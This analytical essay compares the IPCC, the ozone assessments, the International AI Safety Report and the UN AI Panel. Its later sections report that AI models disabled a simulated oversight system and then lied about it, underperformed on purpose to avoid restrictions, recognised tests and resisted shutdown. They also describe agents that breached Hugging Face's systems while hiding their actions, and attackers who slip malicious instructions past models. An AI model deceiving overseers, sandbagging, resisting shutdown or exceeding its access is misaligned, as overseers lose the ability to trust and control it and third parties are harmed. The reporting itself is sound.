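Under every option, the report on climate science appears before the technical phase ends and the other two appear after it. All three would be ready for the November conference under options 1 and 4. The governments are therefore arguing over whether ministers will have new reports on impacts and on cutting emissions when they reach their conclusions.

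Many developed countries, the small island states and the least developed countries want all three reports by then. In Lima, Vanuatu said that a delay would deprive countries of important science before major meetings. The Netherlands said in Bangkok that reports published after the stocktake would be much less relevant to policy.

Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya have resisted this schedule. They argue that more time would protect scientific rigour, ease the burden of reviewing drafts and let more countries take part, according to *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues* (Basu, 2026). India told the Addis Ababa session that it was concerned about the "meaningful participation" of scientists from developing countries. Patricia Nying'uro, who handles IPCC matters for Kenya, has argued that researchers in poorer countries need time to do and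 publish studies before the IPCC stops accepting new literature. Saudi Arabia objected to a plan "driven by the political priorities of a select group", and Russia called option 3 ideal.

The scientists and the other governments have answers to most of these objections. The co-chairs said they had deliberately made the review periods overlap so that experts could compare drafts. Saint Kitts and Nevis pointed out that the cycle is shorter than the last one because it has fewer special reports. Luxembourg added that the fifth cycle was a fairer comparison, because the pandemic had delayed the last one, and that the schedule wasn't rushed compared with the fifth.

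The poorest countries are asking for the earlier date, which makes it hard to believe that the delay is mainly for the benefit of poor countries. Saudi Arabia and Russia also have an obvious interest in a stocktake with less fresh evidence on cutting fossil fuel use. But Kenya is not a major oil exporter, and the problem it describes is real. Kari de Pryck, who studies the IPCC at the University of Geneva, told Carbon Brief that "clearly, there is obstruction", but that some of the comments on inclusion were legitimate.

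The long meetings have shut out poorer countries. The 2025 session in Hangzhou ran more than 30 hours over schedule, and many small delegations had left before the final decisions, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC report timeline still undecided after 'most difficult' meeting in China*. Varadhan (2026) reports in *Top global climate science body suspends meeting without deal* that the IPCC suspended its session in Addis Ababa after many delegations from island states and the least developed countries had to go home.

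The timetable was also tied to the budget, because the competing schedules included different meetings in 2027 and the IPCC could not easily plan that year's spending without choosing one. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the Addis Ababa session reports that governments also failed to agree on a budget, which left the organisation in a "serious funding crisis". The IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, called the meeting a "profound disappointment".

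Governments met again online in early December. Early on the 4th, they agreed to fund the IPCC's work for 2027 but put off the timetable until their next session, in Singapore in March. The IPCC announced that work on all its planned reports could continue. Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reports that Robert Vautard, a French climate scientist who co-chairs the group on climate science, called that announcement "misleading" and said work could go on, but under very difficult conditions.

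Skea had said earlier in the year that all three reports could be ready for the stocktake only if governments chose a timetable before the end of 2026. Governments will now miss that deadline. The authors have kept drafting on the assumption of an early schedule, so they may still finish in 2028. But each postponement makes the later dates more likely, so the countries that want those dates can get them without persuading the others.

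If the assessment were late, ministers could still use UNEP's annual reports on emissions and adaptation or the International Energy Agency's energy forecasts, as many did in the first stocktake. But governments have not approved those line by line, so an unwilling negotiator could dismiss them more easily. Matti Goldberg, a former official of the UN climate secretariat, told Carbon Brief that having the assessment reports in 2028 would put countries under much more pressure, though it would not change their basic interests.

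### Summaries that governments do not approve

The ozone assessments suggest that governments will act on a summary they haven't approved. Governments twice tightened the limits on CFCs after reports whose text the scientists had settled among themselves. China and India stayed out of the treaty at first because of money, not because they lacked a say over the wording.

The ozone scientists had some advantages that climate scientists lack. From 1989 they wrote for governments that had already signed a treaty with binding limits, so they didn't need a line-by-line session to get them to accept that the danger was real. The timetable for assessments is also set by that treaty, so a government that wanted to delay the science would have to break or amend the treaty. At the IPCC, a government can delay the science just by withholding its consent.

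The International AI Safety Report has no treaty behind it, and the experts whom governments nominate can only comment on its drafts. So no government can strike out a figure, as an oil exporter can when governments approve the summary of a climate report. But because governments don't approve the findings, a British minister can't remind a Chinese counterpart that Beijing approved one on, say, the loss of control over AI.

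The count by Mach and colleagues suggests that a report on which governments only comment might keep most of the benefits of their involvement. Two-thirds of the changes to the 2014 summary on impacts followed written comments, and officials have to read a draft to comment on it. But the IPCC's authors may take written comments seriously because the same governments can block the text a few weeks later. AI researchers face no such threat and could more easily ignore an awkward comment from the Indian or Saudi government.

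### The UN AI Panel and its governments

Governments had to choose between these designs when they negotiated the UN AI Panel in 2025. Tony Oweke recalled that developing countries wanted a formal way to guide the panel and richer countries opposed it.

The developing countries had reason to worry about a panel chosen only for expertise. A few countries, above all the United States and China, have most of the leading AI companies and a large share of the researchers. Such a panel would probably reflect this, and might focus on the dangers of the most advanced models while neglecting countries that can barely get access to them. A government without many AI scientists of its own has few other ways to influence the questions. The 1995 biodiversity assessment also showed what can happen when scientists write for governments that never asked for the report.

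The richer countries could point to the IPCC, where governments were already failing to agree on a timetable. If the AI panel needed consensus among governments, any country with a large AI industry could delay a report that threatened that industry, and other countries could delay one to gain leverage on something else. Delays might do more damage than they do for climate, because a report on AI goes out of date much sooner.

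"Formal link" can mean several things, though, and some are riskier than others. Governments that comment on the list of topics help make the report relevant and can't stop it from appearing. Letting them approve the summary is riskier, but the record from Madrid to the 1.5°C report suggests that most important findings survive it. The power to withhold a date or a budget is more dangerous still, since a government can use it without disputing a finding. The book chapter *Governmental approval* treats the IPCC like any other UN organisation, accountable to the governments that founded and fund it, and the IPCC's scientific authority doesn't remove that dependence.

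The resolution that created the panel gives governments a limited role. The UN Secretary-General recommends the 40 experts and the General Assembly appoints them, but they serve in a personal capacity and do not represent their countries. The resolution calls for a report every year, so governments don't have to agree on a new timetable each time. The co-chairs answer questions from the General Assembly up to twice a year, which gives every government a chance to complain in public, but no government approves the reports. Members serve for three years, so governments that want more influence will get another chance when the assembly appoints the next group in 2029.

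## Can a joint assessment keep pace with AI?

No government has to approve the text of the International AI Safety Report or the UN AI Panel's reports, so the experts who write them can publish as soon as they finish. They may still be too slow. Ozone scientists could take four years over an assessment because the atmosphere changed little in the meantime, but AI companies release more capable models every few months.

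### From open letters to Bletchley Park

People have worried about losing control of intelligent machines since the first computers. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) traces the concern to Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener, who wrote mainly for scientists and the public. Large groups of experts began to address governments in 2023, after ChatGPT had made the technology famous. That March, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, asked companies for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than the best existing one, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused. In May, several hundred researchers and developers, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority".

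The one-sentence statement gave ministers no evidence to check, and many experts disagreed with it. Even so, the United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration that November, before any joint report existed. The declaration named misuse, cybersecurity and problems of control among the risks of the most advanced systems, so the scientists who wrote the report did not have to put those subjects on the agenda and could concentrate on how much evidence there was for each.

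In *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) count the declaration and the commissioning of the report among the summits' early achievements. They think the summits worked partly because they were held regularly and dealt with a subject that no other forum covered. Bengio is a co-author, so this isn't an independent evaluation, but the regular summits did give the report deadlines. The second edition, for example, had to be ready for New Delhi in February 2026.

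Seventy-five experts produced the interim report in six months, while the IPCC took 21 months from its first meeting to its first report. In a closing note in *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, Bengio (2024) admitted that the rush had left many important issues out or covered them only briefly, such as AI's effect on the environment and the "AI divide", meaning that people around the world do not benefit equally from AI. The next edition, with 96 contributors, had a section on the environment and one on the divide in AI research.

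### Who writes, who comments and who pays

Most of the authors work at universities and research institutes in North America and Europe. However, Chinese experts have taken part from the start, unlike Soviet and Chinese scientists in the best-known ozone assessment of the 1980s. One author works for Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation, and two of the senior advisers are at Tsinghua University. China has nominated a member of the Expert Advisory Panel for every edition. The United States did so for the first two editions but is missing from the 2026 list.

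Outside specialists read the early drafts. The writers then send a combined draft to the advisory panel, the senior advisers, and reviewers from companies and civil society. The writers decide for themselves which comments to accept.

Bengio kept companies out of the interim report to avoid conflicts of interest. He then invited them to submit evidence, because they do much of the research on what their systems can do and how to make them safer. By 2026 the reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Zhipu, a Chinese developer, reviewed the 2025 edition, but no major Chinese developer is on the 2026 list. The writers put an asterisk next to references that come from AI companies or largely from their staff, so readers can see how often a finding depends on a company's own account.

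Britain provides the operational support. Its AI Security Institute shares the secretariat with Mila, the Montreal institute where Bengio works, and the British government owns the copyright. Bengio wrote that the government's agreement to the writers' complete independence was important to him. Relying on one government for support is much simpler than the IPCC's arrangement, in which 195 governments have to agree on a budget, and this helps explain how the first version could appear in six months. But it also makes the report more dependent on Britain's continued support than the IPCC is on any single government's.

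### How the experts record disagreement

For the interim report, the secretariat tried to reach consensus among the members of the advisory panel, then offered to publish any remaining disagreements. Only Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's nominee, accepted. He thought the tone was too negative and might make the outlook seem bleak whatever governments did, which could weaken the report's effect on policymakers. He also asked for more on human rights assessments and on AI's effects on education and democracy.

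Neither the American nor the Chinese nominee recorded an objection. That is weak evidence that they agreed, because members gave only technical feedback and their governments had not promised to stand by the text. An official who dislikes a finding can keep quiet if they don't have to sign it.

The later editions describe disagreements where they arise rather than in a separate section for dissent, usually in the form "some experts think this and others think that". This is an honest account of the most disputed risks, but it leaves out how many experts hold each view. A minister who reads that some experts consider a catastrophe implausible and others consider it likely cannot tell whether the second group is a handful of people or half the field. The IPCC's terms, such as "very likely", at least stand for a range of probability.

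### Why the 2026 edition covers less

The 2026 edition dropped bias, privacy and copyright, along with the first edition's sections on the environment, market concentration and the global divide in AI research. Bengio and colleagues wanted to concentrate on the most uncertain dangers and to avoid repeating the work of the UN AI Panel, which had a broader remit.

A narrower report is quicker to write and easier to update, but the dropped subjects include some that matter most to poorer countries. In the foreword to the same edition, India's minister wrote that safety in the Global South depends on inclusion and fair access to computing power and data. A government with those priorities now has to wait for the UN panel to address them, and it has less reason to read a report about frontier AI risks.

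### What successive reports found about loss of control

Loss of control is a good subject for comparing the editions because each has a section on it. The term refers to AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it.

| Report | Finding about existing systems | Experts' views on future risk |
|---|---|---|
| Interim, May 2024 | risk "appears negligible" | implausible, likely, or unlikely but severe |
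| First edition, January 2025 | unable to undermine human control, with rudimentary versions of some relevant abilities | implausible, likely, or a "modest-likelihood" risk |
| Second edition, February 2026 | early signs of relevant abilities, but not enough to cause loss of control | implausible, or likely enough to deserve attention |

The experts' disagreement about the future hardly changed in 21 months, but the evidence about existing systems changed a great deal. In 2024 they had little evidence beyond mathematical models of idealised agents and a few case studies. By 2026 they could cite laboratory experiments in which models had disabled a simulated oversight system and then made false statements about it. In other experiments, models scored lower than usual on tests of their abilities after researchers told them high scores would lead to restrictions.

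Models had also begun to recognize when they were being tested. This is a problem for the assessors as well as the companies, because much of the assessors' evidence comes from tests. If a model behaves differently when it detects a test, a reassuring result is weaker evidence than it used to be.

In analysing the risk in 2025, the experts asked whether future systems would be able to undermine control and whether they would do so. In 2026 they added a third condition, the setting in which people deploy a system, including whether the system can reach a power grid or spend money. The addition is useful to governments, which can't easily control what a model learns in training but can restrict what it has access to.

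One of the main reasons the 2026 edition gave for its finding about existing systems was that agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) failed at long tasks. That was the evidence in the section most likely to go out of date.

### How quickly the evidence goes out of date

The 2025 edition was finished on 5 December 2024. Before it came out the following month, OpenAI announced test results for a model called o3, which did much better than earlier models on several of the hardest tests of programming, abstract reasoning and science. Bengio had to add a note at the front saying that AI had gained abilities since the experts assessed its risks. He admitted that o3 had made a breakthrough on one of these tests that he had thought out of reach until recently.

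The team responded by publishing shorter reports between editions. The first Key Update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), published in October 2025, said that AI was moving too quickly "for a single yearly publication to keep pace". It reported that the best models solved over 60 per cent of the problems in a standard set of real software tasks, up from about 40 per cent in late 2024. Several developers had also added safeguards to new models because they couldn't rule out that the models would help someone make a biological weapon.

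In a second update under the same title, published in November, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) looked at safeguards. The number of companies with published plans for managing the most serious risks had more than doubled in a year, to at least 12. But attackers given ten attempts to slip malicious instructions past a leading model still succeeded about half the time. So within ten months of the first full edition, governments had newer evidence on the dangers and the safeguards.

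The length of task that AI can complete gives a rough idea of how often such updates are needed. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person. A model's "50 per cent time horizon" is the length of task that it completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, METR (2026) found in November that this horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

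The 2026 edition used evidence published before December 2025, so by December 2026 its newest evidence was 12 months old. At METR's rate, the tasks that models could complete half the time doubled in length 3.3 times over those 12 months, so they became roughly ten times as long (2^3.3 ≈ 10).

The answer depends heavily on the doubling time. The 2026 edition gave an average of seven months since 2019. In July the UN AI Panel put the doubling time for the complexity of tasks at four to seven months, according to the journalist Olivia Le Poidevin.

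| Age of the evidence | Doubling every 7 months | Every 4 months | Every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1.2 times | 1.4 times | 1.5 times |
| 6 months | 1.8 times | 2.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 12 months | 3.3 times | 8 times | 10 times |
| 14 months | 4 times | 11 times | 15 times |

The last row matters because the evidence in an annual report is already about two months old when the report appears. Officials are still relying on it just before the next edition comes out, when it is about 14 months old.

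METR's own figures are a reason for some caution about the fastest rate. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and up to 27 hours in November 2026, a doubling every 4.2 months. But METR had switched to new and harder tasks by then, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. Doubling every 4.2 months, the horizon would grow about sevenfold in a year, which is still far too much to leave out of a report.

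Figures from successive reports also can't always be compared directly. The October 2025 update reported that the 50 per cent horizon had grown from 18 minutes to over two hours in a year. Four months later, the 2026 edition reported that agents could "reliably" complete some tasks that take a programmer about half an hour. The half-hour figure is lower because it requires a higher success rate, not because AI had got worse.

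The ozone assessments had to keep up with much slower change. In the mid-1980s, the amounts of the two main CFCs in the air were rising by about 5 per cent a year, so they grew by 22 per cent in the four years between assessments. At METR's rate, the length of task that AI can complete grows by that much in about a month, which is too little time for a group of 100 experts to agree on each new report.

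Most of the text doesn't age that fast. An AI that can complete tasks ten times as long isn't ten times as dangerous, and METR's tasks are mostly about software. The account of how models come to pursue the wrong goals is about as useful as it was a year ago, but the statement that agents could not yet work by themselves for long periods is less useful now that some models complete day-long software tasks half the time. Writers can partly address this by giving the rate of change as well as the current level, so that an official who reads the report nine months later can make a rough correction.

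### The UN AI Panel's first reports

Governments were slow to set up the UN panel, taking 17 months from the proposal to the appointment of its members. A group of UN experts proposed a panel modelled on the IPCC in September 2024, as The Star's *AI development cannot be left to market whim, UN experts warn* (2024) reports. The General Assembly created it 11 months later, and appointed its 40 members in February 2026 over American opposition, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026).

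The panel itself worked much faster. It first met in March 2026 and published a report on 1 July. Its co-chairs are Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* (2026) describes the panel's mandate as documenting where scientists agree and disagree, without prescribing policy. The mandate excludes military AI, so the panel can't assess the uses that rival states probably fear most from each other.

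The UN panel's preliminary report covers seven areas, including the economy, security, human rights and child safety. Its central warning is that safeguards cannot keep pace with what AI can do. On loss of control, the experts wrote that there were "no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions", according to the Kurdish news outlet Rudaw, and that some systems had resisted attempts to shut them down. The February edition of the AI Safety Report made a different kind of statement, concluding that existing systems could not cause loss of control. Both statements can be true, but the UN panel's sounds much more alarming.

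The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI timed its *Preliminary Report* to give governments a common scientific starting point for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Governments had five days to read it. The panel's web page for the report offers the executive summary in all six official UN languages, but the full text only in English and French. An official in Beijing or Moscow who doesn't read either language well has to rely on the summary.

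The summary's main message did reach China through official channels. Within hours, the Chinese state news agency Xinhua published *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), which quoted Bengio's warning that science could not guarantee that AI would not cause catastrophic harm. The article shows that the warning was acceptable to print in state media, but it isn't a statement of government policy.

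The report also drew criticism. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, approved of a passage that blames harm mainly on decisions about how to design and deploy AI, but objected, as his title suggests, that the panel lost sight of the people who make those decisions. The objection matters because officials who come to think of AI as a force that develops on its own may overlook the companies they could regulate.

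### The brief on the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first thematic brief about the incident on 21 September, as world leaders gathered in New York for the General Assembly. The panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), dates the breach only to "this summer", so the panel took less than four months to publish the brief. By comparison, nearly three years passed between the British paper on the ozone hole and the Ozone Trends Panel's conclusion about what caused the hole.

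The panel concluded that a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and a setting that allowed it had occurred together in a real system outside the laboratory. The AI Safety Report had set out the same three conditions in February. Having this framework ready probably saved the panel some time, and officials who had read the earlier report would have recognised it. Bengio chaired both groups, which also helped, but it means that the two reports are not fully independent confirmation of each other.

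The panel considered two explanations for the incident. The simpler is that people neglected basic cybersecurity and safeguards had fallen behind. The more worrying is that current training methods can produce agents that pursue goals nobody gave them, violate safety instructions and hide what they are doing. A company can fix the first problem with better security, but if the second is real, more capable agents might plan around the safeguards designed today. One incident isn't enough to determine how much each explanation contributed, but the panel took the second seriously because researchers had seen misaligned goals elsewhere.

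People stopped the incident, and the panel did not predict a severe loss of control. But it warned that stopping this one did not guarantee that people could reliably control more capable agents. It also defined loss of control more broadly than the AI Safety Report had in February, as any situation where people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. The February definition requires that regaining control be impossible or extremely costly, which it was not here. A minister who read only the headlines could easily miss that part of the apparent change between February and September comes from the definition.

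Because the panel worked so quickly, it released an "advance unedited version" before outside researchers had much time to publish their own analyses. The General Assembly cannot order a private company to hand over its records, so any fast assessment of an incident depends on what the companies involved choose to disclose. The brief's suggestions include incident reporting and independent scrutiny, which aviation and medicine already use. If governments required these for AI, the next brief could use better evidence.

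In a speech to the UN Security Council two days after the brief, Bengio called for governments to license the most advanced AI, require liability insurance and agree on a common way to report incidents (*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, on his website). He noted that leaders of many countries had called for control of frontier AI that week. The brief may have encouraged them, but they had all heard about the incident too, and it was frightening enough that it could have prompted their calls on its own.

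The panel's reports may not prescribe policy, but his appearance weakened that separation, because the co-chair was recommending quite specific policies within the week. IPCC chairs have also been tempted to do this. Scientists on a panel are still entitled to their opinions, but a government that dislikes licensing now has an easy excuse to treat the brief as part of a campaign.

### Plans for the next editions

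The UN panel plans to publish its next annual report in time for the second Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, about ten months after the preliminary report. It plans to publish more thematic briefs before then. At METR's rate, the length of task that AI can complete would grow almost sevenfold in those ten months, so governments will have to rely heavily on the briefs to stay up to date.

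Plans for a third edition of the International AI Safety Report are less definite. At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, Bengio promised continued support for independent assessments of this kind, according to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level* (2026). He also said the biggest change since the previous edition was agents that work for long periods, use people's passwords and interact with one another. A third edition on the same calendar as the second would appear in February 2027 and could assess the incident at greater length, using evidence available by the end of 2026.

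The two groups now overlap more than they intended. The AI Safety Report gave up its broader topics to complement the UN panel, but the panel chose loss of control, the report's speciality, for its first brief. Duplication wastes experts' time, but it also means that governments would still have one source of advice if the other lost its funding or political support.

### The four dates

AI reverses the usual order of the second and third dates.

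| | Date | Other possible dates |
|---|---|---|
| First expert warning to governments | March 2023, open letter calling for a pause | May 2023, statement on extinction risk |
| First joint assessment | May 2024, interim report | January 2025, first full edition |
| First text in which rivals accept the danger | November 2023, Bletchley Declaration | none earlier |
| First binding limits | none between rivals by December 2026 | domestic and regional rules from 2025 |

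Rival governments accepted the danger of AI eight months after the first warning about it in this table, compared with about 11 years for ozone and 13 for climate. However, the ozone and climate dates refer to treaties, while the AI date refers to the Bletchley Declaration, which is not binding. If the third date required a treaty, the table would have no third date for AI.

Governments did not need a joint report to sign the Bletchley Declaration. They had seen ChatGPT, had heard warnings from company heads as well as professors, and gave up very little by signing. The reports may have deepened their understanding since then, but so far the public evidence for this is mostly at the shallowest level, such as the forewords that British, French, South Korean and Indian ministers have written for different editions.

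The fourth date is missing because the existing rules come from individual jurisdictions. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) describes two of them. A California law requires developers of the most advanced AI to identify and report certain incidents, including loss of control. The code of practice under the EU's AI Act says the companies it covers must assess and reduce the risk of loss of control. The act also applies to American and Chinese companies that offer their models in Europe, so it can bind developers from both countries without an agreement between their governments.

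## What happens when a major power rejects the report?

The United States signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023, but in February 2026, under a different president, it declined to back the second International AI Safety Report. It is too early to know how much this will affect governments' understanding of AI. The record for climate is longer. Over thirty years, American politicians and lobbyists attacked the IPCC's authors, questioned its findings and withheld funding, and the United States finally left the panel.

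### The attack on Benjamin Santer

In a newspaper article in June 1996, Frederick Seitz accused the IPCC of corrupting peer review and singled out Ben Santer's chapter. Seitz had not worked on the report or attended the Madrid meeting. A few weeks earlier, the Global Climate Coalition, a lobby group for oil, coal and car companies, had circulated similar accusations of "scientific cleansing". Seitz suggested that governments might do better to abandon the IPCC's work on climate science and find more reliable advisers. Santer and about 40 colleagues replied in the same newspaper, and Santer spent months defending himself.

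The American government took Santer's side. When Tim Wirth announced support for binding targets in Geneva that July, he also said the administration was "not swayed by" the allegations. Most ministers at the conference endorsed the IPCC's report in a declaration. Some governments, including oil exporters, objected, so the conference only took note of the declaration.

The attack therefore had little effect on governments at the time, but it may have affected scientists more. Brysse and colleagues found that scientists who remember a public row become more cautious, and an author who had seen what happened to Santer that year would have good reason to choose milder wording.

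### The White House asks for a second opinion

In March 2001 President George W. Bush rejected the Kyoto Protocol. In May the White House asked the US National Academy of Sciences which parts of climate science were most and least certain, and whether the IPCC's summaries differed in substance from its full reports.

The academy had less than a month to answer. It assembled 11 scientists under Ralph Cicerone, who had warned Congress about ozone in the 1970s. They included Sherwood Rowland, one of the two chemists who identified CFCs as a threat, and Richard Lindzen, a well-known critic of mainstream climate predictions. The committee wrote in *Climate Change Science* (2001) that it "generally agrees with" the IPCC's scientific report on human-caused climate change. It thought human activity had likely caused most of the recent warming, but could not rule out a significant natural contribution.

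The committee's one criticism of the summary was that it put more emphasis than the chapters did on the main causes for concern and less on the reasons for uncertainty. The committee attributed this to scientists and officials writing the summary together. But the American authors it consulted said that nobody had made changes without the consent of the scientists leading the chapters, and that most of the changes made little difference.

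Five days later, Bush cited the academy in a speech and accepted that the rise in greenhouse gases was due largely to human activity. He also stressed the remaining uncertainty and called Kyoto "fatally flawed". The national check improved what the president was willing to say about the science but did not change his policy. This fits the theory of interests quite well. It also supports the idea that a government accepts a finding more easily from its own experts, although those experts largely confirmed what an international group had written.

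The administration then opposed the IPCC's chairman, Robert Watson, who had earlier led the effort to write a single ozone assessment. ExxonMobil had asked the White House in a February 2001 memo whether the United States could have him replaced. In April 2002 the administration backed Rajendra Pachauri, an Indian engineer and economist, who beat Watson by 76 votes to 49. American pressure was not the only reason Watson lost, since many developing countries wanted a chairman from the developing world.

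The change of chairman did not make the IPCC's findings milder. Under Pachauri, the IPCC raised its confidence that greenhouse gases had caused most of the recent warming from "likely" to "very likely", and Bush's delegates approved the new wording in 2007.

### Stolen emails and an outside review

In November 2009, a few weeks before the Copenhagen climate conference, someone stole more than 1,000 emails from climate scientists at the University of East Anglia in England and put them online. In the most quoted one, a scientist wrote of a "trick" to "hide the decline". The decline was in temperatures estimated from certain tree rings, not in measured temperatures. These estimates had stopped matching thermometer readings after about 1960. Saudi Arabia's chief negotiator nevertheless told the BBC that the emails showed no link between human activity and climate change.

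Several British inquiries followed. The most thorough, led by Muir Russell, a former civil servant, did not doubt the scientists' honesty and found nothing to undermine the IPCC's conclusions. But it found that the scientists had not been open enough with critics, and that a graph one of them made for a 1999 WMO publication was misleading.

By then journalists had also found the false claim about Himalayan glaciers. In March 2010 Pachauri and the UN Secretary-General asked the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, to review how the IPCC worked. The council appointed 12 people, led by Harold Shapiro, an economist and former president of Princeton. They came from ten countries, including China and India, and one of them was Mario Molina, Rowland's partner in the CFC discovery.

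The committee examined the IPCC's procedures but did not redo its science. In August 2010 it concluded that the process had been successful overall, but that some authors had expressed high confidence in statements with little evidence. It also found that the IPCC had no policy on conflicts of interest and was slow to correct errors. The IPCC adopted such a policy and a procedure for correcting errors in 2011.

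In December 2009, soon after the emails appeared, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) formally found that greenhouse gases endangered health, and in July 2010 it rejected petitions that used the emails to challenge the finding. In February 2011 the US House of Representatives voted 244 to 179 to stop funding the IPCC, but the measure did not become law. The emails seem to have given politicians who already opposed climate policy a better argument, but they did not change the conclusion of the EPA, which had studied the evidence.

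### The American exit from the IPCC

The next attack came from the US government itself. In February 2025 the Trump administration kept its delegation away from the IPCC's session in Hangzhou. Katherine Calvin, NASA's chief scientist, co-chaired the IPCC's group on cutting emissions and could not go either. NASA cancelled a contract for staff who supported her group, and in March it closed her office. On 7 January 2026 President Donald Trump ordered the government to leave 66 international bodies, including the IPCC and the 1992 climate convention.

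US funding is a large sum for the IPCC, though a tiny one for the United States. The US Government Accountability Office found that American agencies gave the panel about $31 million between 2001 and 2010, including $12 million for a working group's support staff. Losing a donor of that size makes the 2026 funding crisis harder to solve, but the timetable dispute, which also held up the budget, would have happened anyway.

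The IPCC has lost fewer authors than many scientists feared. Governments usually nominate authors, but observer organisations can too, so American universities and the American Geophysical Union formed an alliance to put names forward. The IPCC chose dozens of scientists based in the United States for its seventh assessment.

However, these authors mostly work at universities, and the administration withdrew the government scientists, whom Haas would expect to have the most influence. The IPCC can still learn from American scientists, but American officials will learn less from the IPCC because they will no longer read its drafts or collect comments from other departments.

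Inside the United States, a second opinion worked in 2001 but not in 2025. That July the Department of Energy published a report by five scientists it had chosen for their doubts about mainstream climate research. They argued that estimates of the economic damage from warming were exaggerated. The EPA cited their work when it proposed to withdraw its 2009 finding. The National Academies reviewed the evidence on their own initiative and reported in September that the harm from greenhouse gases was "beyond scientific dispute". Within a week Trump told the UN General Assembly that climate change was the "greatest con job ever perpetrated on the world".

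Unlike Bush, who had asked the academy a question and used part of the answer, Trump's administration did not ask. Even so, when the EPA completed the withdrawal in February 2026, it relied mainly on a narrower reading of the Clean Air Act rather than on the five scientists' arguments. Its lawyers may have expected to lose an argument about the science in court. If so, the accumulated evidence still limited what a hostile government could do, although it did not stop the withdrawal.

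Other governments did not follow the American lead. China, India, Russia and Saudi Arabia all attended the IPCC's session in Addis Ababa in October 2026 and argued about when to publish the next reports. Their stubborn resistance to the schedule suggests that they expect the reports to matter.

A government that has left also loses its veto, so the remaining members could find it easier to approve some sentences. But an American negotiator in 2030 will be able to say truthfully that the United States never approved the seventh assessment. Returning would still be simple, because the IPCC is open to any member of the UN or the WMO, and a future president could just send a delegation.

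### The United States and the 2026 AI report

The American position on the International AI Safety Report changed more quietly. The Department of Commerce was listed in the 2025 edition. Bengio confirmed that American officials commented on drafts of the 2026 edition but declined to back the final version. The department gave no public reason. It may have disliked something in the text, or it may have been avoiding international agreements generally, since the report came out less than a month after Trump's order to leave the 66 bodies.

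China kept its nominee on the advisory panel. Bengio and colleagues list 33 writers, nine of them at American universities, which shows how little the writing team depended on Washington. The American refusal had none of the practical effects of the exit from the IPCC, because no government approves the text or pays a fixed share of the costs.

Two weeks later Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House science office, led the American delegation to the AI summit in New Delhi. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (Kratsios, 2026), he told the delegates that "we totally reject global governance of AI". He said that policies focused on "speculative risks" would protect established companies from competitors and keep developing countries out of the AI economy. He also complained that the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance had an atmosphere of fear, and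 called climate and equity other "risk-focused obsessions" that served as excuses for central control.

Kratsios neither mentioned the safety report nor disputed its findings. Most of his speech was about selling American AI. He said that four American companies planned to spend nearly $700 billion on AI infrastructure that year, and that more than three-quarters of the users of leading American AI platforms lived abroad. A country in that position has much to lose from international rules and can expect others to want them. The theory of interests would predict this speech whatever American officials believe about the dangers.

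According to Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, the United States still endorsed the Delhi Declaration, as did China, although Washington had refused to join the statement from the Paris summit a year earlier. The administration evidently objects less to signing texts with rivals than to signing texts that might lead to rules.

The United States supported a UN resolution on military AI in 2024, but in 2025 it voted against a similar one, alongside Russia, North Korea, Israel and Burundi. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* quotes the US explanation that the text risked "creating a global governance regime" with central control over a critical technology. The United States had held an election between the two votes, but military AI had not become any safer.

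### Three decisions at the UN

The UN AI Panel has been before the General Assembly or its committees several times, and the results look like a steady loss of agreement:

| Decision | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025, creating the panel and the Global Dialogue | consensus | | |
| February 2026, appointing the panel's 40 members | 117 | 2 | 2 |
| November 2026, committee draft on the UN's role in AI | 79 | 57 | 47 |

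In August 2025 the United States chose to let the AI resolution pass without a vote, even though it was willing to stand alone on another issue that day. At the same meeting it demanded a vote on cooperation with a group of former Soviet states and cast the only vote against, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

Six months later the United States asked for a recorded vote on the panel's members. Only Paraguay joined it in voting no, while Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* gives the American delegate's reasons. She called the panel and the Global Dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and urged the UN not to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic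 and strategic competition. The panel only writes reports, so it can do neither, but her government may have expected rules to follow from those reports.

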